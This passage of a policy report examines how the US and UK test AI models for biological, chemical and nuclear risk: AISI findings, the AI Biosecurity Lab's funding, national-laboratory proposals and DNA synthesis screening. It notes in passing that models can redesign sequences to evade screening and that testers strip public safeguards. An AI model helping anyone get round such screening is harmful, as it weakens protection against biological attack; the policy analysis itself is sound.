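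Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. Because each company hires its own auditor, the accord creates the financial dependence that Liu's proposal is meant to avoid.

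On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Energy Department or a health agency.

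The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, but it could be due nearer the middle of the month if the period began when the Force started work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that work had started.

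The Force's early work has mostly concerned incidents and hacking. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, and on 12 November it discussed national standards for reporting them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Public accounts of its meetings up to early December do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

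## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for biological and chemical risk and publishes some of its findings, whereas in June 2026 American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. In October 2026, the British government announced a second body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both receive taxpayers' money but rely on models that mostly belong to American companies. AISI lost access to some new models in September at the White House's request. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide two-thirds of the lab's announced resources, none of it in cash.

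### The chemical and biological team

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it in February 2025 and made national security and crime the focus of its work, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

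The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, describes a team of virologists, bacteriologists, machine learning researchers, behavioural scientists and specialists in weapons policy. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The recruit must pass two levels of security vetting, the higher for people who regularly work with top secret material. AISI can therefore have the same people write a test and read secret intelligence about weapons programmes. CAISI depends more on experts borrowed through the TRAINS Taskforce.

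It is less clear how much AISI works with the government's own laboratories. The advertisement lists experience at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) or the UK Health Security Agency as an advantage, and mentions "external wet-lab collaborations" for checking whether computational results hold up in experiments. So AISI seems to arrange laboratory work through others, whereas Romero-Severson and colleagues had Los Alamos's laboratories and staff. AISI does not appear to have published an account of any model test it ran with Dstl, which works on defence against chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down.

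Companies give the AI Security Institute (AISI) their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. AISI doesn't approve or ban models, and its testers remove many of the restrictions in the public versions, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, though it did not say how many of those tests covered biology or chemistry.

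### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its fullest public results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The tests begin with open-ended questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. For comparison, AISI gave the questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model first beat the biologists in 2024, and the best models now exceed the expert score by up to 60%.

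That figure must mean 60% more than the experts' score, at least in chemistry, where a lead of 60 percentage points would put a model above 100%. If it refers to biology, where models are further ahead, the best model scored about 61%. The comparison also depends on who counts as an expert. AISI accepted people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, for example, who may know little about laboratory technique. Its chart uses 38% as the experts' score in biology, but its text gives an average of 40–50% for biologists with doctorates. Against the midpoint of that range, 45%, the same model would be ahead by about 35%.

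The more practical tests are closer to what an attacker would need. In one test, a model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In late 2024, AISI first saw a model write protocols that its assessors judged accurate, and it has since shown in a wet lab that such protocols are feasible. In another test, the model works out why an experiment failed. The best systems were up to 90% better at this than human experts.

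A model that is good at troubleshooting may still be of little use to someone who can't describe the problem, and many of Active Site's novices might not have been able to. AISI's troubleshooting score is therefore a better measure of how much a model could help a trained person than of how much it would help a beginner.

AISI has also studied beginners and concluded that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also found that models might cut the time it takes to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells, from weeks to days.

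The sentence about novices is consistent with the trial by Active Site, in which a few novices completed the core tasks with AI and about as many did so without it. AISI's sentence doesn't compare novices with and without AI, so it doesn't show uplift. AISI's broader conclusion, that some of the barriers keeping risky research to specialists "are eroding", is reasonable given the evidence from protocols and troubleshooting, but that evidence doesn't measure how many more people could now make a weapon.

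### Specialised biological tools

Like chatbots, models trained on biological data, such as those that design new proteins, can be misused, and many developers let anyone download them. The White House's testing framework reportedly leaves out open models, but one of the two biological studies that AISI announced on 26 October 2026 is about them.

In that study, the AI Security Institute examined whether developers could make open protein models safer by leaving hazardous data out of their training. It found this effective and selective, which suggests that a developer can remove a dangerous ability without ruining the model's other abilities. However, the protection might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on their own data. Filtering might still deter an amateur, but a capable group with the missing data could perhaps undo it.

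The other study tested whether AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers publish a paper about a dangerous tool but give the tool only to approved users. If an agent can recreate the tool from the paper, restricting access does much less to prevent misuse, and developers would have to consider withholding parts of the paper too.

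### What AISI keeps back

AISI is more open about hacking than about biology. In 2026 it published assessments of the hacking abilities of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It appears to have published nothing comparable about a named model's biological abilities since 2024. Readers can use its figures for the best model's performance to see how fast the field is moving, but not to check Anthropic's claim that a particular model has not reached CB-2.

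The last detailed accounts covering biology describe tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which AISI ran jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research. AISI withheld its own biology results for o1.

AISI and CAISI still work together. In July 2026, AISI published their joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but it covered only hacking. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing before the assessment came out, so AISI's website may sometimes be the only place to read about CAISI's work.

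AISI has the same reasons as CAISI to keep the details of its biological tests private, but it too could name the models it has tested and say whether it agrees with their developers' ratings.

The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, promises a second trends report within twelve months to assess models' abilities in biology and inform policy. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI decide which biological outcomes would be worst, then identify the abilities that could lead to them, before writing tests. If AISI followed that order in its next report, readers could judge whether a higher score mattered. Its current figures combine abilities that would help almost any biologist with those that would matter most to an attacker.

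### Losing access in September 2026

In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

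The problem then affected other models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

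The White House asked to see the models first but did not ask for a permanent ban. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". However, the companies had already launched these models, so any later British test could not be a pre-deployment evaluation.

Washington reversed its position in October after lobbying by British AI minister Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He also said a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,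 minister says*.

AISI's money, security-cleared staff and good relations with the companies did not protect it. A developer is unlikely to defy its own government to honour a voluntary agreement with a foreign one. British law could not entirely solve this problem. Parliament could require a test before a model goes on sale in Britain, but a company under pressure from the US government might then delay its British release.

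### What the Biosecurity Lab will receive

Ministers announced the AI Biosecurity Lab later in October. The fullest description, apparently the government's own launch text, appeared in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are different kinds of support, so it would be misleading to call it a £300 million laboratory.

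| Contributor | Contribution | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access to its most capable relevant models | None announced |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support | None announced |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration and possibly trusted access to its models; no value given | None announced |
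| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its biological models and expertise; no value given | None announced |

Model credits are prepaid use of a company's own product, so the lab can't use them to pay a virologist or buy a DNA sequencer. They also cost the company less than their face value. For example, a developer that spent 40p (an invented figure) on running its model for every £1 it charged would spend £40 million on £100 million of credits if the lab used them all, and nothing if the lab used none.

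The lab is therefore more likely to run short of cash than of credits. A hundred scientists at the top of AISI's advertised pay scale would cost about £17 million a year in salaries and pensions. The public money would cover them for about six years if the lab spent nothing on equipment, premises or experiments. The launch text does not specify how long the £100 million has to last, but it states that the government also hopes to attract philanthropic funding.

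Trusted access may help the scientists more than the credits, because vaccine researchers need to ask about dangerous viruses and credits don't help if the model keeps refusing to answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 originally had filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, according to Hindustan Times, and the company cut these mistaken refusals by about 85% in August. OpenAI will provide access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, which it set up in May for vetted developers of pandemic tools and government partners.

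According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the same announcement included £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, which brings the government's biosecurity initiative to £165 million, and a separate £120 million for AISI.

### Whether the lab will test models

The lab's first task is to develop tools that detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. For example, it might use a model to search hospital and wastewater data for signs of an unfamiliar virus, and then to suggest parts of the virus that a vaccine could target.

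Hindustan Times gives the lab a second aim, making sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The launch text is vaguer. It lists preventing biological threats as part of the lab's mission and risks "enabled by advances in AI" as part of its research, but it does not mention testing companies' models or judging their safeguards. AISI already does both and is getting more money, so model testing will probably stay there.

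This division makes sense because a tester looks for the worst that a model can do, while the lab's scientists will want the model to be as useful to them as possible. But the scientists will also be among the heaviest users of lightly restricted models in biology, and they may find dangerous abilities that a planned test would miss. The launch text does not explain how they would report these to AISI, or whether a company could ask them to keep the findings confidential.

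### Depending on the companies

The argument for the lab's design is that it allows faster work. The two companies can offer their models without waiting for the lab to finish a procurement contest, and because the lab is outside a government department, it may find it easier to hire people whom AI companies also want. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees the lab as part of a wider British strategy of forming new institutions outside existing departments.

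The lab might hesitate to criticise companies that supply so much of what it uses. This risk is smaller than it would be for AISI, because the lab probably won't grade its suppliers' safety. But the lab will help the medicines regulator decide how to regulate medicines designed by AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are developing AI for drug research. A strict rule could cost them business, and the lab would be advising on it while using their credits.

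Lock-in is also a risk. If the lab builds a national outbreak detector around Claude or an OpenAI model and the credits run out, public health agencies will have to pay full price for the model or rebuild the detector. Having two suppliers helps only if the lab designs its tools to work with either. Even then, the US government could restrict both suppliers together, because both are American. In June 2026 it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's leading models, which would have made Anthropic's credits worth much less to a British laboratory.

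People also move between government and AI developers. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that he influenced the deal improperly, but the connection is a reason to publish the deal's terms.

The announced safeguards for the lab's independence are weak. The government says the lab will be independent and partly publicly funded, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from academia, industry and charities. It promised details of the committee later. An advisory committee can improve the science, but it can't protect a director who publishes something embarrassing unless it has power over appointments or budgets. The launch text does not rule out committee seats for the companies that supply the lab.

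The funders of Active Site's trial had no authority over its design. The British government could write similar protections into the lab's agreements by guaranteeing the credits for a fixed period, whatever the lab publishes, and by not letting the companies veto its findings. It may already have done so, but it has not published the agreements.

### How the American arrangements differ

Britain's testing has no stronger legal basis than America's, since AISI and CAISI both rely on voluntary agreements. The July progress report says the UK government will consider options for legislation on the risks of AI-enabled biology when parliamentary time allows. American officials have more power in practice because the companies are under their jurisdiction.

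AISI is more open than CAISI. It has published expert baselines and results for both biology and chemistry, which CAISI apparently has not. It also has a much larger budget. But neither institute has told the public whether independent testers agree with the developer's rating for biology, which is the most important question for a particular release.

The American system has closer links to weapons laboratories than the British one. Britain's Biosecurity Lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes these agencies' centres as government owned and operated. The centres cover disease and defence against biological attack, which suits the lab's purpose, but they do not work on nuclear weapons. Britain appears to have no public counterpart to the NNSA's work on Anthropic's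 nuclear filter.

These older laboratories also have far more public money than the new one. The government has announced £1.83 billion for the network, including £580 million for Porton Down, which is about 18 times the lab's cash. They will be able to keep working if a company withdraws its models. So will the American national laboratories, which also use the companies' models but have their own budgets, buildings and staff.

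## Proposals to give the national laboratories a standing role

The American laboratories are obvious candidates to test AI models permanently because they have their own budgets, buildings and staff. President Biden gave the Energy Department that duty for nuclear risks in October 2024, and President Trump withdrew the instruction in June 2026. A Senate bill that would make testing in the department compulsory appears to have stalled in committee. Biosecurity experts mostly want CAISI to take the lead instead. The evidence supports them on biology and chemistry, but no other organization can replace the laboratories on nuclear weapon design.

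### Biden's memorandum and its replacement

In a national security memorandum, NSM-25, the White House told the Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, to develop "rapid systematic testing" of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. The department had to be able to run classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and secret threat information. It also had to write and update automated tests, give specialists a way to question a model directly, and work out how to move a company's model into a secure facility quickly and lawfully.

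Once the NNSA had a model in a suitably secure system, the department would have 30 days to finish its initial evaluation. It would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, a version given extra training to bring out more of its abilities. Every year it would report its findings to the president and recommend any corrective action, including steps to stop a model disclosing Restricted Data.

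The plans for chemical and biological weapons were more tentative. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI would write a roadmap for classified tests, and the Energy Department would start a pilot project to supply experts and facilities. Jill Hruby, who then led the NNSA, said in the Energy Department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* that the department was unique among agencies in how it merges "science and national security missions".

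The memorandum did not require developers to hand over a model, so they could refuse to take part. It also could not be used to stop a release. After a bad test result, the department could make a recommendation to the president, and CAISI would pass the government's findings and advice to the developer. A president cannot appropriate money by memorandum, so the department would have had to pay for the tests from its existing budget or ask Congress for more.

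Biden left office in January 2025, before any of the deadlines for this work. The nuclear testing capability was due first, in February, and the pilot project was due in July. The public record does not show whether the department met either deadline.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum still gives the Energy Department work on AI. The department must help plan secure computing facilities, including a test range for national security uses, and partner with willing companies to protect their technology from theft and copying. Those partnerships may include joint red-teaming exercises. The published text does not mention testing models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks, though a classified annex due by early September may do so.

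The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and made the government dependent on single vendors. These complaints don't suggest that officials objected to the nuclear tests themselves.

The NNSA can probably do the same tests without the rescinded instruction, since it had begun testing Claude six months before Biden signed NSM-25. But unless the annex restores these requirements, it no longer has to keep testing, finish within 30 days or report every year. An agency with other urgent work can let a voluntary project lapse much more easily than a required annual report to the president.

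### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a compulsory evaluation programme in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Secretary 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including open models, which the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out.

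Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Those who refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The department would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. The bill doesn't name the national laboratories, so the Secretary could use them, hire contractors or do both.

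The bill would not create a licensing scheme, because its ban on release applies only to developers who don't cooperate. A developer whose model did badly would receive a formal report and recommended precautions, but could still lawfully release the model, even if the report showed that it gave excellent instructions for making a nerve agent. The bill is also unclear about whether a developer has to wait for its results before releasing a model.

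The senators wanted to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options for governing superintelligent AI, including nationalisation. This breadth could be a problem for weapons testing, because the programme would have to study models that deceive their makers, damage to labour markets and the erosion of civil liberties, and the bill does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by name.

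It has no funding clause either. An earlier bill, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The money would have paid for AI research and computing as well as risk evaluation, but the bill never became law.

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) took the newer bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address AI's largest risks, even as the White House warned against regulation. But the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both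 chambers pass it first.

### What the Belfer and RAND reports recommend

On 18 August 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center and RAND each published a long report on AI and biological weapons. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a former deputy energy secretary, led the Harvard project. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges Hruby and the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz as advisers, but its main recommendations suggest CAISI, rather than the Energy Department, to set testing standards.

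Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to require biosecurity tests before the release of advanced models above set levels of computing power and biological ability. Companies would also have to watch for misuse and report incidents after release. The main recommendations don't specify who would carry out the tests or what would happen after a bad result. Organisations that arrange independent audits would receive rewards such as tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. Companies would therefore probably pay for much of the testing, with help from taxpayers.

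RAND's report covers much more than AI models. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that the team focused on attacks at least ten times as deadly as the COVID-19 pandemic. She distinguishes three ways AI could contribute. It could help someone acquire a weapon, help them get around controls on materials, or design an agent that does not exist in nature. The report proposes nine overlapping measures because any one could fail.

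*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) outlines measures to restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter attackers. Guerra told Owens that vetted scientists should keep access to the most sensitive biological data while the public loses it. Owens's summary does not describe a role for the national laboratories or a compulsory test, or specify who would pay.

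Other specialists also favour CAISI. Pannu (2025) told a House hearing that CAISI should have the authority to define which biological models pose a risk to society, and the resources to track what chatbots and laboratory robots can do. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that CAISI lead tests of biological design tools with help from the TRAINS Taskforce. The national laboratories belong to the taskforce, so they would help with the tests but not lead them.

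### The argument for the laboratories

The case for giving them a larger role rests on five premises:

1. The laboratories hold secret knowledge that testers need.
2. They employ people with clearance to use it.
3. They have secure computers on which to run a company's model.
4. They have biological facilities in which to check whether a model's advice works.
5. They don't depend on sales of the models.

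If all five premises are true, the laboratories could test models well. The case for having them do so permanently also requires that nobody else could do the work as well for the same money.

Nuclear weapon design meets that requirement. Los Alamos and Livermore design the explosive parts of American nuclear weapons, and a tester needs Restricted Data to grade a model's answers about design. A contractor could hire retired designers, but it would still need the department's data, permission and approved facilities. The NNSA's help with Anthropic's classifier is the best public evidence for the first premise, but nobody has measured how much the secret knowledge improved the classifier.

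In biology and chemistry, the useful secrets are more likely to concern past weapons programmes and current plots, and other agencies hold them as well as the laboratories. NSM-25 assigned Homeland Security to supply threat information and interpret the results of classified chemical and biological tests. The Energy Department's pilot project would also have supplied expertise, but much of the secret information needed for context would have come from another agency.

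Ordinary scientific expertise is even more widely available. Health agencies, universities and contractors all employ people who can judge a laboratory protocol. SecureBio, a non-profit without the backing of a weapons laboratory, reports in its *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in their safety documents.

The second premise depends on how many people at the laboratories understand both a particular weapon and how to get the best out of a model, and no public source gives that number. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the failed bill of 2024, counted more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the 17 laboratories. Most of them work on unrelated subjects such as materials or energy, and a security clearance does not qualify a physicist to assess virology.

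Secure computing is one of the laboratories' strengths, because they already run classified machines that simulate nuclear weapons. But Anthropic prepared Claude for the NNSA's tests through Amazon's cloud business, so an agency can evidently get secure computing from a company, as long as the agency controls the system and who uses it. The laboratories' own machines matter more if a developer won't allow its model's weights on another company's cloud, or if testers need to combine the model with weapons software that only the laboratories have.

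The fourth premise is true but gives little reason to prefer the national laboratories, since Active Site ran its trial without one. Work with dangerous pathogens needs much stricter containment, but some universities and health agencies also have it.

Doing this work at a weapons laboratory also carries a diplomatic risk. If scientists at Livermore followed a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, purely to find out whether the instructions worked, a foreign government might think the laboratory was developing a biological weapon, which an international treaty forbids. NSM-25 asked for safeguards so that others would not mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". A civilian health agency would attract less suspicion, and scientists can avoid most of the problem by using harmless stand-ins.

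### How independent the laboratories are

The laboratories earn nothing from OpenAI's or Anthropic's sales, so they have less reason than the developers to excuse a dangerous model. They could also test more independently than private groups. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* complains that access to models varies between developers and that companies often decide for themselves what outsiders may test. A private group could lose its access by publishing too harsh a report, a risk that a laboratory would not face under a law that made testing compulsory.

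But the laboratories have become customers of the companies they would judge. Lawrence Livermore offered Anthropic's Claude to about 10,000 staff, and OpenAI's models run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A laboratory that relies on a model in its daily work would lose something if the developer withdrew it. The government can also end such an arrangement quickly. Trump has since told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

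A tester that is also a customer can still be strict. Livermore has good reason to want to know about flaws in software that its weapons scientists use, and a large customer can demand answers that a small non-profit cannot. Leniency is a greater risk when the findings concern misuse by the public. A model that helps a stranger with a radiological weapon does not harm the laboratory's own work, but a public dispute about the finding could delay a project that its managers care about.

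The Genesis Mission raises a larger conflict of interest, because it involves the whole department. This federal programme began in late 2025 and uses AI and the laboratories' computers and data to speed up scientific research, with AI developers as partners. Under NSPM-11, the Energy Secretary must also use it for national security. The Secretary would also run the Hawley and Blumenthal programme, so a finding that a partner's model was dangerous might embarrass the officials who had chosen that partner.

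Making the Energy Department the judge of its AI partners would partly recreate an arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. The department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress decided that one agency should not do both and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Atomic Energy Commission's research and weapons work went to a new agency, and then in 1977 to the Energy Department.

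The conflict would be less serious if the department only measured what models could do and another body decided how to respond to the results. Testers could also report to the NNSA rather than to the managers of the Genesis Mission, and the department could publish the value of its contracts with each developer it tests. Those steps would not make the laboratories independent of the president, who appoints the Energy Secretary and can redirect the department's work, as the fate of NSM-25 shows. CAISI has the same weakness, and so would the outside assessors in Mingyan Liu's proposal.

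On balance, the laboratories depend less on model sales than the auditors whom companies will hire under the White House Accord, but they have become less independent of the industry since adopting its products. This loss of independence is a reason to put conditions on their role, but a poor reason to exclude them from nuclear testing, which no one else is qualified to do.

### Speed, capacity, pay and secrecy

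All kinds of testing struggle to keep up with new models. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly identified this as a central weakness in the governance of AI and biology. Weapons laboratories, with their clearances and classified networks, seem unlikely to be faster than anyone else. Even a sympathetic paper, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), argues that the NNSA laboratories need immediate changes to become more agile.

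The 30-day limit in NSM-25 was less demanding than it looks, because the 30 days began only when the NNSA had the model at the right level of classification. If the legal and technical work of moving the model took six weeks, the whole process would take two and a half months. But most of the delay occurs the first time. Once a laboratory has standing agreements, a secure system and a set of automated tests, it can test the next model in days. This is a strong argument for a permanent programme over a series of special projects, at least in nuclear work. It applies less to wet-lab trials, which take months whoever runs them.

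Whether the laboratories have enough staff depends on what the government asks them to do. CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month. To use invented figures, if five nuclear specialists spent four weeks on each of 24 models a year, the work would take 480 person-weeks, or about ten full-time staff. The laboratories could spare ten people from a workforce of 40,000, but the few designers who are best at this work would have to give up other work to do it. The Hawley and Blumenthal programme, which includes tests for deception, job losses and much more, would need a far larger staff.

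Pay is a harder problem because the weapons laboratories can't match what AI developers offer machine learning engineers, even though the contractors that run them have more freedom over salaries than government departments do. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay rules and to create a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on. Developers could also lend engineers to help run their models, provided that laboratory staff chose the questions and graded the answers. The laboratories would then need to compete mainly for people who understand weapons, and they already employ most of the country's nuclear weapons designers.

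None of these proposals has secure funding. Congress could charge developers a fee for each test, as it charges drug companies for Food and Drug Administration reviews of new drugs. The laboratories would be less dependent on developers than an auditor is on the company that chooses it, because developers would owe the fee whatever the result and could not choose another tester. The fee would fit poorly with a voluntary scheme, however, because developers could avoid it by not taking part.

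Secrecy is unavoidable for nuclear design, but extending it to biology would do more harm, as with the classified cyber benchmark. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would extend classified testing to every risk it covers, although one of its stated purposes is to give Congress evidence for making law. Members of Congress can read classified reports, but for everyone else, the laboratories could publish the kind of list suggested above for CAISI and say whether they had found a serious problem with each model.

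### The case for spending on physical barriers

Some biosecurity experts would give priority to the steps an attacker must take after getting help from a chatbot. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi points out that a person with a protocol for making a pathogen still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and writes that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". Such barriers also work whichever model the attacker used, including a stolen or open one that no government tested.

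Synthetic DNA is the best-developed example. Scientists send the sequence they want to a specialist company, and a careful supplier checks it against databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, the head of one such supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that these checks should be compulsory, because a company that skips them may win the order.

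On 5 November 2026, the White House issued rules that will require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, report suspicious orders, and use NIST-verified software to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised.

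These rules have penalties, unlike the voluntary model tests. A researcher who breaks them could lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

The rules also have large gaps. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that check nothing. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, apply only in the United States, and leave out ways of altering DNA that don't start from synthesis. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins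 (2026) is more hopeful about other countries, since foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers.

A bipartisan Senate bill would close the domestic gap by having the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Panjabi wrote in October that the bill had not moved since January, so it has advanced no further than the evaluation bill, even though the leading suppliers support it.

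*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030 that include more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and 90% correctly identifying dangerous sequences. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened, and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, an attacker who picked one supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order through. An attacker who tried three would have about a 63% chance that at least one let it through, but also a 98% chance that at least one caught it.

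The figures assume that an attacker is equally likely to choose any supplier and that suppliers' mistakes are unrelated. Even so, they show why reporting matters as much as refusal. A persistent attacker will probably get the DNA, but will almost certainly be noticed if each supplier reports what it catches. The figures also explain another of Monrad and colleagues' targets, that bad actors should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax, because an attacker who knew would go straight to one of them.

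AI may weaken this barrier. Gammack warns that models can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known threat but keeps its dangerous function. An older federal standard was due to start judging sequences by function on 13 October 2026, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that with eleven days left the government had not issued the promised guidance. The new policy makes NIST responsible, subject to funding, for standards and for attacking the screening software to find its weaknesses. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

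Testing models and screening DNA therefore support each other. If testers find that a new model helps people evade screening, NIST can use the result to improve the screening software before anyone exploits the weakness. NSM-25 gave the national laboratories and other agencies a part in developing screening algorithms. The work would suit the laboratories because it requires expertise in biology, powerful computers and discretion about weaknesses.

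If Congress had limited money for biological risk, it should first extend DNA screening to every supplier and pay NIST to enforce it. The gaps in screening are specific, and closing them does not depend on developers' cooperation or on estimates of uplift, which are still very uncertain after the trials so far. A separate biological testing programme at the laboratories would come later. Nobody has published a comparison of costs and lives saved, so this is a judgement about which gaps are clearest. Panjabi wants independent testing before release as well, and Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

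The argument does not apply to nuclear weapons. Guarding plutonium and enriched uranium is already a major government task, and having a few specialists test models would divert little from it. DNA screening is also irrelevant to chemical weapons, for which the comparable barrier is control over precursors. Livermore's policy research centre reached a similar conclusion about biosecurity alone, calling for "diverse strategies tailored to different sectors" in its workshop summary (CGSR, 2026).

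### A role for each type of weapon

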